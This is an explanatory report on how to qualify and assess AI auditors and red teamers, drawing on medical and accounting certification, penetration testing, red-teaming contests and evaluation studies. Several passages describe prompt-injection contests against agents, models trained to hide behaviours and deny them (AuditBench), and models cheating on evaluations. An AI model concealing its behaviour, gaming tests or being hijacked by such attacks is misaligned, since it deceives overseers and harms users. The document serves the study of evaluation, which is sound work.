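Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared certification exam scores with the ratings that trainee doctors receive at the end of their hospital training. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days, than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter.

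By 30 days, the relative difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%. But more patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was still about three deaths per 1,000 stays. Exam scores did not predict 30-day readmissions or how long patients stayed.

The training ratings predicted none of the outcomes that Gray and colleagues measured. Doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than doctors with low ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

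The same kind of rating does predict how patients feel about their doctors. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, studied 9,340 doctors. Those rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year after training. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports a similar link with patients' survey answers and describes the link with clinical outcomes as less clear.

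Managers' ratings of AI auditors may likewise reflect how well an auditor deals with clients but not whether the auditor finds dangerous faults.

### Doctors with and without certificates

The studies of scores mostly compare people who passed with each other. Specialist certificates are optional for American doctors, so researchers have also compared doctors who hold one with those who do not. Margolis and colleagues cite research in which certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. In another study, heart attack patients had 19% lower mortality if their internist or cardiologist was certified. However, doctors who seek certificates may differ from other doctors in many other ways. In the analysis by Abulela and colleagues, certification did not significantly predict deaths, though the estimate favoured certified doctors.

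Changes in the rules allow a better comparison. When the internal medicine board began to require some doctors to renew their certificates, researchers compared them with doctors of similar age who did not have to. Care from the doctors who had to renew cost Medicare $167 less per patient per year, with no loss of quality. Women who had not previously been screened for breast cancer were 8.5% more likely to get a mammogram if their doctor had to renew. Renewal includes continued learning, so these results are only indirect evidence for a first exam. Rebecca Lipner, who co-wrote the chapter by Margolis and colleagues and some of this research, works for the board that issues the certificate.

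### The 150-hour rule for accountants

Entry requirements also have drawbacks. In the United States, only certified public accountants can legally audit public companies' financial statements. They must pass a national exam, and they used to need 120 semester hours of college, about four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and every other US jurisdiction eventually followed. Supporters argued that a fifth year would attract better candidates, improve their communication skills and strengthen their commitment to the profession.

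Because states adopted the rule at different times, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) could compare changes in the number of exam candidates at universities before and after adoption with changes elsewhere. The rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by 15%. It deterred some who would probably have failed all four sections of the exam, which might have been harmless, but also strong candidates of the kind who pass all four at once.

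To check whether quality had improved, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 accountants in 11 states. Those who had qualified under the new rule did not get promoted faster, become partners sooner or stay longer at their firms, and they left public accounting at similar rates. Their job descriptions, which he used as a sample of their writing, were slightly shorter and no more or less complex.

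Promotion may be a poor measure of audit quality, though promotion and tenure did correlate with audit outcomes at the state level. Barrios accepts that he may have missed a real effect and that people may report their careers inaccurately, but people with master's degrees were promoted faster, so some differences were detectable in the résumés. The results also changed between drafts. An earlier version of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants under the rule left public accounting faster and earned more. Higher pay might mean that employers valued the extra education, or only that accountants had become scarcer.

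The design of the rule may also explain the result. Most states did not require more hours of accounting and business, so candidates could fill the additional 30 hours with a second major or courses outside any degree. An extra year of unspecified study is very different from training in tasks that a practice analysis has identified as important. The study also provides little evidence about the value of the exam, because accountants had to pass it before and after the change.

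The burden fell unevenly. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that the decline in entry was 13% greater for minority candidates than for others, and evidence on parental income and financial aid pointed to the cost of the additional year as a reason. At least half of the states have since moved to create routes that need less education and allow experience to replace some of it, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*

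Requiring a master's degree for AI auditors has no demonstrated benefit, and losing 15% of the applicants would be a large loss in a field with few qualified people. A certifying body might still want the requirement because a degree is easy to check.

### Penetration testers

Penetration testing is the established occupation closest to AI red teaming. An organisation hires penetration testers to break into its computer systems and report the weaknesses, so that it can fix them before criminals find them. Several governments have published descriptions of the work.

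The NICE framework, the US government's common vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs, consists of numbered statements of tasks, knowledge and skills. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a list of them that includes "Knowledge of penetration testing tools and techniques" and knowledge of cryptology. These statements are useful for comparing jobs or planning a course, but they are too broad to base exam questions on, because knowledge of tools could mean recognising their names or knowing when their output is wrong.

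A U.S. Department of Labor (2024) framework for apprentices is closer to observable behaviour. It divides penetration testing into job functions, marks competencies as core or optional, and provides a scale from 0 to 4 for rating an apprentice's level. The core competencies include obtaining written permission for the test, setting a timeline and gathering information about known threats. A list of only technical attacks would omit the first two, even though a tester who attacks a system without permission may be committing a crime.

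Official lists also differ over which jobs include this work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Penetration tester* gives "advanced vulnerability assessment analyst" as another title for the job. The Department of Defense's *Vulnerability Assessment Analyst Career Pathway* lists risk assessment as a core task for its analysts and penetration testing as an additional one. An employer who used the American list to choose red teamers would give too little weight to penetration testing, the main part of the job.

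These documents describe what the work involves. To test whether the listed skills predict performance, researchers would need to give the same flawed system to testers who differ in those skills and compare what they find. Until then, a framework is supported only by evidence about its content, as a medical exam is before anyone has tracked how the doctors who took it perform.

Some security certificates require candidates to complete practical tasks. The PenTest+ exam from CompTIA, an American industry body, combines multiple-choice and hands-on questions, according to TechTarget's *On a penetration tester career path, flexibility and curiosity are key*. The hands-on questions resemble a work sample test, but the Canadian results suggest that realism alone may not be enough.

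The European Union's rules for testing the defences of financial firms instead set experience requirements for testers. Experience predicts performance weakly, and mostly in the early years of a job, so a short minimum is easier to justify than a long one.

### What AI auditing can borrow

AI auditing can adopt the practice analysis and the methods for setting a pass mark almost unchanged, but not the timetable. Margolis and colleagues suggest repeating a practice analysis every seven to ten years, and today's language models did not exist a decade ago. Medicine has a faster procedure that would suit AI better. When advice on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the developers of the US licensing exam reviewed the related questions without waiting for a new survey. An AI certifying body could likewise review its related questions whenever evaluators discover a new way for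 models to cheat.

Frequent changes to an exam require a steady supply of candidates, because examiners use candidates' results to test new questions and to check whether this year's exam is harder than last year's. Some medical specialities have fewer than 50 candidates a year, and Margolis and colleagues report that the boards for these specialities have trouble with both tasks. A certificate for AI auditors could start with as few candidates.

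Deciding which tools to allow is also harder. The American Board of Internal Medicine lets candidates consult an electronic reference during its exam, as doctors do at work. In a randomised experiment, access to the reference did not change what the exam measured, partly because candidates had too little time to look everything up. A language model can answer an exam question in seconds, so a time limit protects the exam much less. Examiners could let candidates use a model and ask them to find the errors in its analysis, which is closer to what an evaluator now must do.

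Medicine differs most from AI auditing in its records. Researchers could study doctors because regulators log complaints and hospitals record deaths together with the doctor in charge. To do the same for AI auditors, someone would have to keep a register of who led each audit, what it covered and which faults were found afterwards. Even a perfect register would fill slowly. The 696 upheld complaints in the Canadian study came from 22,585 years of practice. At the same rate, 100 auditors would take more than 200 years to accumulate as many.

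The register should also name the auditor's firm and describe the access the developer gave. In Pennsylvania, patients' survival varied more between hospitals than between doctors. If AI audits follow the same pattern, a well-qualified auditor at a firm with poor tools or little access may miss more than an average one with good support. Researchers who recorded only individuals' exam scores could not separate the effect of an auditor's ability from the effects of support and access.

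## Experiments and contests that measure people who test AI

Nobody yet keeps a register of AI audits and the faults that surface afterwards, so researchers have to measure testers in other ways. This is hard mainly because nobody knows how many faults a model has, so a tester who reports 12 may have found most of them or hardly any.

### Ways to score a tester

The easiest measure is the number of confirmed findings, but that number depends on who or what confirms them. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses from two language models under attack. For one model, the share of responses counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the responses, but their verdicts differed on 39 of the 48 that a human annotator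 had labelled as successes.

A red teamer's score could therefore depend heavily on the grader. One grader missed 14 successful requests for misinformation, which would make a specialist in misinformation look weak. Another gave credit for 32 responses that were apparently refusals. Human graders have limits too. Wan and colleagues point out that someone who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. One of them assigned all the human labels, so the labels are a point of comparison and may contain errors.

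The instructions that testers receive also affect the count. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then simulated 22,500 attacks, giving the same attacker different instructions. Instructions that described the risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successes than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm also led to more successes, while those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. The simulated attackers were language models, so the effects on people may be larger or smaller. Still, testers' scores from different exercises are hard to compare, especially as time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

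Planting faults in a model gives examiners a known total to score testers against. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An automated investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the most helpful extra tool. The success rate varied even more with the behaviour. Through chat alone, the investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Human testers' scores would probably also depend heavily on which faults the examiner planted.

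Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could submit ten guesses and get credit if any was right. This scoring is reasonable for comparing tools, but it does not penalise false alarms. Suppose Tester A flags 90% of faulty models but also 60% of sound ones, while Tester B flags 70% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. A would rank first on a test that contains only faulty models. But if 10 of every 100 models in practice are faulty, A flags 63 models, of which 9 are faulty (14%), while B flags 16, of which 7 are faulty (44%). Exams that use planted faults to assess auditors should therefore include some models with no planted fault.

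A repeat evaluation can give a rough estimate of the total when nobody has planted anything. Suppose two testers examine the same model independently. The first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first tester therefore found two-thirds of the second tester's faults. If the first tester found the same share of all the faults, the total is about

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

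Together the testers found 25 faults, which leaves about 5 that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that one tester's finds are unrelated to the other's. Testers who trained together tend to find and miss the same faults, which makes the estimated total too low and both testers look better than they are.

Some real findings also fail to repeat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, many failed on the model they had first worked against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Language models' answers vary from one run to the next, so a second tester who cannot reproduce a fault has not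 shown that the first tester was wrong.

Later incidents are closest to what the public cares about, but they are slow to appear and hard to trace to a tester. No incident follows if an evaluator reports a fault and the developer fixes it, or if the evaluator misses a fault and nobody triggers it.

### Differences between testers

Testers differ greatly in how much they do. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the Anthropic exercise mentioned earlier, in which paid American crowd workers attacked the company's models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyse 400 days of activity on Crucible, their company's website of AI security puzzles. The data from these two studies and from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe are some of the largest records of how people attack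 AI models.

| Exercise | People | Attempts | How unevenly people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | About 50 people made 80% of attempts |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 | One person made 18% of attempts; half of all users made 18 or fewer |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | The top 50 people made about 88% of attempts |

In the contest, the top 50 people also had about 88% of the successes. If these were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and stood out mainly because they tried more. A ranking by total successes would then largely measure how much time people had. It would also count variations on one idea as separate findings. For example, one participant turned a single impressive discovery into 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios.

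Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each crowd worker was, and found that some were particularly good at getting harmful answers from the model. They could not explain why, because they collected the attacks anonymously and did not know the workers' expertise. Pay may have contributed to the difference, since workers were paid for each set of conversations and some filled their sets by changing a word or two in the same request. Interviews with red teamers might suggest better explanations, but would not measure how well they perform.

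Differences in skill are easiest to see on hard tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the first challenge, but only about 34% solved the last. The first challenge separates about 850 pairs of players, meaning that one player solved it and the other did not, while the last separates about 10,600. An examiner who wants to rank red teamers needs mostly tasks like the last one. On Crucible, where the puzzles were harder overall, 41% of users never solved any.

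### Experts, novices and automated testers

Few contests record what participants knew beforehand. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did so for an ordinary security contest in which people had help from AI. Participants who rated themselves highly on both AI and security contests generally scored highest. Of those who knew AI well but had little contest experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of expertise completed at most one challenge.

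For an employer, this suggests that knowledge of AI can partly make up for a lack of security experience, but the evidence is thin. Judging by the percentages, the group with AI expertise may have had as few as 11 people. Only three participants had security experience but little knowledge of AI, and two of them completed at most one challenge. The contest also measured attacks on ordinary computer systems, which may call for different skills than attacks on a language model.

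Some red teams recruit people for their knowledge of a particular harm. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that face stereotypes each spent about 45 minutes trying to get a model to produce harmful answers. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded and 14 were ambiguous, which puts the success rate between 63% and 80%. Participants reported that the work took a lot of mental effort. The study had no comparison group of people who do not face those stereotypes, so it cannot show whether personal experience helped. A useful comparison would give both groups the same model and have graders judge the answers without knowing who obtained them.

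Testers who use automation often do better than those who work by hand, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. On Crucible, people solved 69.5% of the puzzles on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. But they chose their own method, and those who can write attack software may be better at the puzzles anyway. The comparison also mixes automation with persistence, because Mulla and colleagues initially labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and as manual if it had 10 or fewer, so someone who gave up after five tries went into the manual group. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were faster.

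Automated testers vary in skill as much as people do. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a system that attacked AI coding assistants in a series of competitive rounds. One assistant looked fairly resilient in an early round, when 22% of attacks succeeded, but an improved version of the tester later succeeded in over 90% of its attacks. The researchers had to recognise the assistant by the wording of its refusals, and its developers may have changed it between rounds. But if it was largely the same system, the early success rate was low mostly because the tester was weak.

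### Contest success and audit judgement

None of these studies followed contestants into audit work, so the correlation between contest results and performance as an auditor is unknown. There are good reasons to doubt that it is high. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers awarded prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. Auditors also have to argue convincingly that a system is safe enough to release, or explain why the evidence does not support a conclusion either way, and nobody could win a prize for doing either.

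Contests also correct their errors unevenly. In that contest, automated judges gave the first verdict and government experts reviewed appeals. Only participants whose attacks were wrongly rejected had a reason to appeal, so undeserved credit was likely to stand. An auditor who was as lax about unwarranted findings would soon lose the trust of the developers being audited.

A direct study would give former contestants the same audit, with some sound systems among the faulty ones, and have judges score the reports without knowing contest ranks. Until someone runs such a study, an employer can reasonably treat a strong contest record as evidence of persistence and skill in attacking models, and seek separate evidence of judgement.

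### Errors in settings, answers and grading

When evaluators measure what a model can do, their own mistakes can make the model look weak. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search.

The organisers at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. An evaluator who trusted the answer key would have understated the model's ability by two percentage points for each faulty solution.

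Checking the key was practical because so few answers disagreed with it. An evaluator whose model gets 21 of 50 right, as one agent did, has 29 disagreements to investigate, most of them probably the model's errors. Checking only the disagreements also misses some errors in the key, since a model that makes the same mistake as the expert is still marked correct. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and Chandra and colleagues accepted the different conventions the agents had chosen. When models perform at or above expert level, questioning the answer key is now an important part of checking the grading.

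Technical settings caused other apparent failures. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no valid answer to one problem because it kept reaching its output length limit, but it solved the same problem in a separate run without web search. GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without, largely because one early sign error carried through a set of linked problems. Each agent attempted the problems only once under each condition, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that web search made GLM worse at physics. To avoid such mistakes, evaluators need to read the records of failed attempts and repeat the important ones.

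When there is no answer key, graders rely on judgement. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale of success. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was only .32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to .49 with the ratings reduced to success or failure, and to .55 with the attacker's own rating also left out. These reviewers were freelancers, and specialists might agree more. Some attacks asked for dangerous technical instructions, and only someone who knew the subject could tell whether the model's answer would work.

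### TasteVal: experts against models

Evaluators also have to decide which experiment to run next and how to interpret its result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 experts with AI models on these decisions. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They and the models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model.

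Each expert or model described an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The expert or model then chose the next experiment, continuing until they had used 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip or 120 hours had passed. Since the same agent did everyone's programming, differences in the results should mostly reflect the experiments they chose and the conclusions they drew.

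The main measure is how much computing an expert or model needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure compares the model with the best human attempt on each problem, so a typical expert would have been further behind. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study does not show how well an expert and a model would do together.

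The best experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. They first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This is a serious weakness in an evaluator, who may have to decide whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one or only scored higher by chance.

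The results also depended on how hard the researchers tried to draw out a model's ability. The older Claude Opus 5.0 did better as they let it think for longer. In a set-up that made it keep thinking between experiments, it was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as in its best standard setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no improvement. Its results in that set-up were statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5. An evaluator who tried only the standard settings could have reported a clear gap between the two models that more thinking time might close.

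In most of the study, people and models could track their progress with a practice score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models, and the models' efficiency fell by about half. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried this harder version, so comparing the models' results on it with the experts' results is unfair to the models. But safety evaluators often work without a clear score, since there is no formula for how dangerous a model is.

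The researchers also used an AI auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every attempt, and people reviewed each case it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models. The human review protects against false accusations but not against cheating that the auditor missed, and one of the models the auditor checked was Opus 5.5 itself.

### What this means for a list of skills

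TasteVal gave everyone a problem to work on, so it did not test whether models can tell which problems are worth studying. Two other studies suggest they are weaker at this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do, and the agents fell well short. *IdeaTaste* used the researchers' choices as its standard, so a model would get no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued.

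In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. The experiments they ranked first were better than a random pick, but there was no clear evidence that they were better than the ones the models had written down first. This result is also tentative because other AI models judged the experiments' value.

Together, these studies weaken the assumption, common in lists of evaluator skills, that a person will do every task. The 24 experts in TasteVal designed experiments for days without writing the code for any of them. In the invented examination described earlier, programming was worth 21 of 100 marks, mainly because the task of drawing out a model's full ability depended heavily on it. If a model wrote the code for that task and the evaluator checked it, the examination's experts might lower the task's link to programming from 3 to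 1 and raise its link to spotting anomalies from 1 to 3. Programming would then fall to 13 marks, and spotting anomalies would rise from 10 to 18.

Job analysts could handle this by asking, for each task, whether a person does it alone, supervises a model or leaves it to the model. The answers will soon be out of date, because the efficiency of the leading models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. For now, the evidence supports keeping people responsible for choosing what to test, judging whether a result is real and investigating disputed answers.

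Supervising a model takes skill of its own. In AuditBench, tools that uncovered good evidence often failed to improve the automated investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or did not reach the right explanation from the evidence. A human supervisor would have to notice these failures, which people usually learn to do by first doing the work themselves. Chandra and colleagues raise a similar concern about physics, where models can now solve problems that used to be a young researcher's first project. Employers may therefore want trainee evaluators to practise some tasks by hand even after models can do them faster.

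## Interviews, job adverts and published skill lists

Researchers who run contests and experiments choose the tasks themselves, so their results are weak evidence of what testers do in an ordinary week. Interviews and job adverts give some idea of testers' ordinary work, and several organisations have published lists of what testers should know or do. However, no full job analysis of AI evaluators, red teamers or third-party auditors appears to be public.

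### What red teamers describe

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with people who do. The interviewees included technology company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

One of them described a varied day. He reads about new models and threats, plans tests with colleagues, sets up the testing environment and runs the attacks. He analyses the results, writes a report and suggests improvements to other departments. Others had much narrower jobs. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and checked whether the company's comment-writing bot used them. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would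 repeat them. Someone could do that job well without learning to find harms that are missing from the list.

Red teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would require expensive rework. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to save trouble later. Another team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for promotion, but later ordered the attacks to stop. The red teamer said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

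The critical incident technique collects stories like these, and they point to requirements that a list of attack methods would miss. A red teamer may have to defend a finding that a manager wants to bury, and explain it to people who don't want to hear it. An examiner could describe the boss's hint and ask candidates what they would do next. But candidates risk nothing by giving the right answer, while the red teamer in the interview had to keep working for that boss.

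Some of these requirements depend more on the employer than on the tester. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Training these testers to present findings would help only a little if no senior staff had to listen to them.

Few participants drew on research about the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's platform. Bringing in experts did not always solve this problem. One company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who knew the standard questionnaires but not how generative AI works. Users found the questionnaires confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot delivered them, and the company shortened them. Those psychologists would have been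 fully qualified under a skill list that required only "domain expertise."

Another participant thought that knowing how developers trained a model could make red teamers less creative, because they look for faults in the same ways. Most skill lists treat such knowledge as an advantage. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving training details to a randomly chosen half of the testers and comparing how many planted faults each half finds.

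The participants also made little use of automated tools, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. This finding is probably the most out of date. The sample is small, and the researchers found some participants through earlier interviewees, so the study shows what can happen in this work but not how often it does. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* adds 26 interviews and observations at three public red-teaming events. A job analyst could take incidents and tasks from both studies and survey a larger group on how common and how important each one is.

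### The strain of playing an attacker

Red teaming can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes why it may differ from content moderation, the job of reviewing harmful material that other people have posted. A red teamer plays a malicious user, draws harmful material out of the model, documents it and starts again. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for instance, a tester may have to learn how white supremacists talk and then write like them.

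Pendse and colleagues, who did no interviews themselves, cite a study in which red teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, meaning guilt or shame at acting against their own beliefs. The red teamers felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. If that pattern is common, employers who give the most disturbing assignments to their most successful testers could be harming the people they most need to keep.

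Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect people from strain. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual learner, even though they knew the learner was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when the learner communicated only through text. However, people in Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise felt positive about their tasks. The amount of strain probably depends on the material. Someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network is likely to see fewer disturbing things than someone who tests for sexual abuse imagery.

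Pendse and colleagues borrow their remedies from other occupations. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character, and talk with colleagues about how a part made them feel. Photographers who cover wars write down how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body, so that they notice early when they need a break. Managers can vary social workers' caseloads. Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these methods on red teamers. The methods are reasonable to include in a training course, but there is no evidence yet that people who master them do better or last longer in the job.

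A certifying body that screens candidates for resilience instead risks relying on stereotypes. Ren and colleagues describe an e-commerce company where managers decided that reviewing AI-generated pornography was harming male red teamers and that women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. The managers gradually moved the work to women. They had no test of who would cope and used a stereotype to decide who would be exposed to the harm.

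Most companies in that study offered no formal psychological support. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) warns that the well-being of content moderators went unexamined for too long, and that the same could happen with red teamers. A certifying body can teach testers to monitor themselves, but employers have to provide support and time away from the worst material.

### What a job advert can show

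Adverts are easier to collect than interviews and show what employers are willing to pay for. In its *Red Team Specialist* advert, OpenAI seeks someone to test how much its models could help hackers and whether its safeguards work. The duties include designing evaluations, attacking models by hand, building automated tests, and checking whether outsiders can hijack AI agents. The tester also has to turn findings into recommendations for engineers and policy staff.

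In its job advert, OpenAI accepts candidates with deep knowledge of either cybersecurity or model evaluation, as long as they have a working knowledge of the other. All candidates need to write code, think like an attacker and explain technical findings clearly. The advert doesn't specify a degree, certificate or number of years in the field, which fits the evidence that these predict performance poorly.

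An either-or requirement is hard to express in an ordinary examination. Suppose three candidates take a test with one part on security and one on evaluation:

| Candidate | Security | Evaluation | Average of at least 70 | At least 70 in each part | At least 85 in one part and 50 in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ben | 50 | 90 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cleo | 70 | 70 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

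The last rule is closest to what OpenAI wants, and it reverses the results of the rule before it. An analyst could not tell which rule to use from a job analysis that only averaged importance ratings. The analyst would also have to ask whether one person needs both skills in depth or can rely on a colleague for one of them.

The advert also includes an important task that the earlier invented examination missed. OpenAI's tester has to judge whether a model's behaviour would make a real difference to an attacker, given how reliable the behaviour is and what attackers can already do without it. None of the examination's five tasks covers this. Suppose experts added it with an importance of 5, a linkage of 3 to knowledge of cybersecurity, and linkages of 1 each to measurement and writing. Knowledge of cybersecurity would then rise from 0 to 12 of the 100 marks.

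Gaps in an advert are harder to interpret. OpenAI's advert does not mention reading transcripts for signs that a model cheated, or comparing automated graders with human ones. Its testers may well do both, because an advert has room for only a few duties and employers often leave out what they take for granted. Employers also have little reason to describe unpleasant parts of the job, such as disturbing material or arguments over a release date. An advert describes the person an employer hopes to find, and the person hired may lack some of the listed skills and still do well. An analyst could interview that person a year later and ask which of the advertised duties they had spent time on.

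Large collections of adverts can show how common a job is. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) analysed 20,662 LinkedIn adverts for five data and AI jobs. Despite much speculation about prompt engineering as a job, only 72 were for prompt engineers, and those emphasised communication more than designing prompts. A similar count for AI evaluators would be useful, but searching by job title could miss much of the work. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined 1,143 American adverts for privacy jobs and found that employers often add AI risk and compliance to existing privacy roles.

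Even a complete count would measure how often employers mention a skill, not how much the work depends on it. Nearly every employer asks for good communication, while perhaps only a few ask for the ability to spot a faulty grader, even though missing one can invalidate a whole evaluation.

### How the published lists were made

Lists written for courses, workforce planning or audit reports are more systematic than adverts. In *Artificial Intelligence Red-Teaming*, Javadi, Buxton and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on red teaming and common weaknesses in AI systems' code, training, models, networks and outputs to identify competencies for university courses. They object that a well-known public contest in 2023 reduced red teaming to writing manipulative prompts, although many AI systems are not language models and have other weaknesses. They conclude that people need foundations in both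 AI and security, since most organisations will use models that someone else trained.

Starting from weaknesses is a good way to find out which attacks a red teamer should understand, but it is less likely to reveal the rest of the job, such as agreeing on the scope of a test or persuading a manager to act on the result.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, give a much broader list in *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (2026). It is a draft workshop agreement, which interested parties can produce faster than a full standard. It describes the tasks, competences and skills of roles across the whole AI workforce, and builds on existing European frameworks for information technology jobs. CEN-CENELEC describes it as a "snapshot" of a changing field, based on current practice, expert consensus and observable trends. About 270 of its pages are educational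 profiles and about 90 are role profiles, so it should be most useful to people who plan courses. CEN-CENELEC also intends it for people who design certificates, but they would need more than expert consensus to show that the listed skills matter.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has the closest thing to a public task list for AI evaluators. The numbered tasks in its *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* include testing AI tools against attacks in realistic conditions, choosing methods to evaluate performance, and reporting deficiencies with possible solutions. The role is part of the DoD Chief Information Officer's *Cyber Workforce Framework*, which lists representative tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities for each of its 74 roles. DoD marks some items as core to a role. For example, knowing how to automate the testing and deployment of AI software is core both for people who test AI and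 for people who build it.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, take a different approach and list what an audit report should disclose. Five of their questions concern the auditors' expertise:

- What relevant specialist knowledge, such as cybersecurity, do they have?
- Have they evaluated similar systems before?
- How familiar are they with this particular technology?
- Do they hold relevant accreditations or certificates?
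- Did they receive training for this evaluation?

Two more questions cover the auditors' social background and which groups' perspectives they represent. The team can answer for its members as a group to protect their privacy.

These questions help a reader judge an audit but do not set a standard. A team could truthfully report that none of its members had ever evaluated a similar system, and that would fully answer the question. Staufer and colleagues drew the items from 25 papers and refined them through interviews with 10 experts. Some experts said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work.

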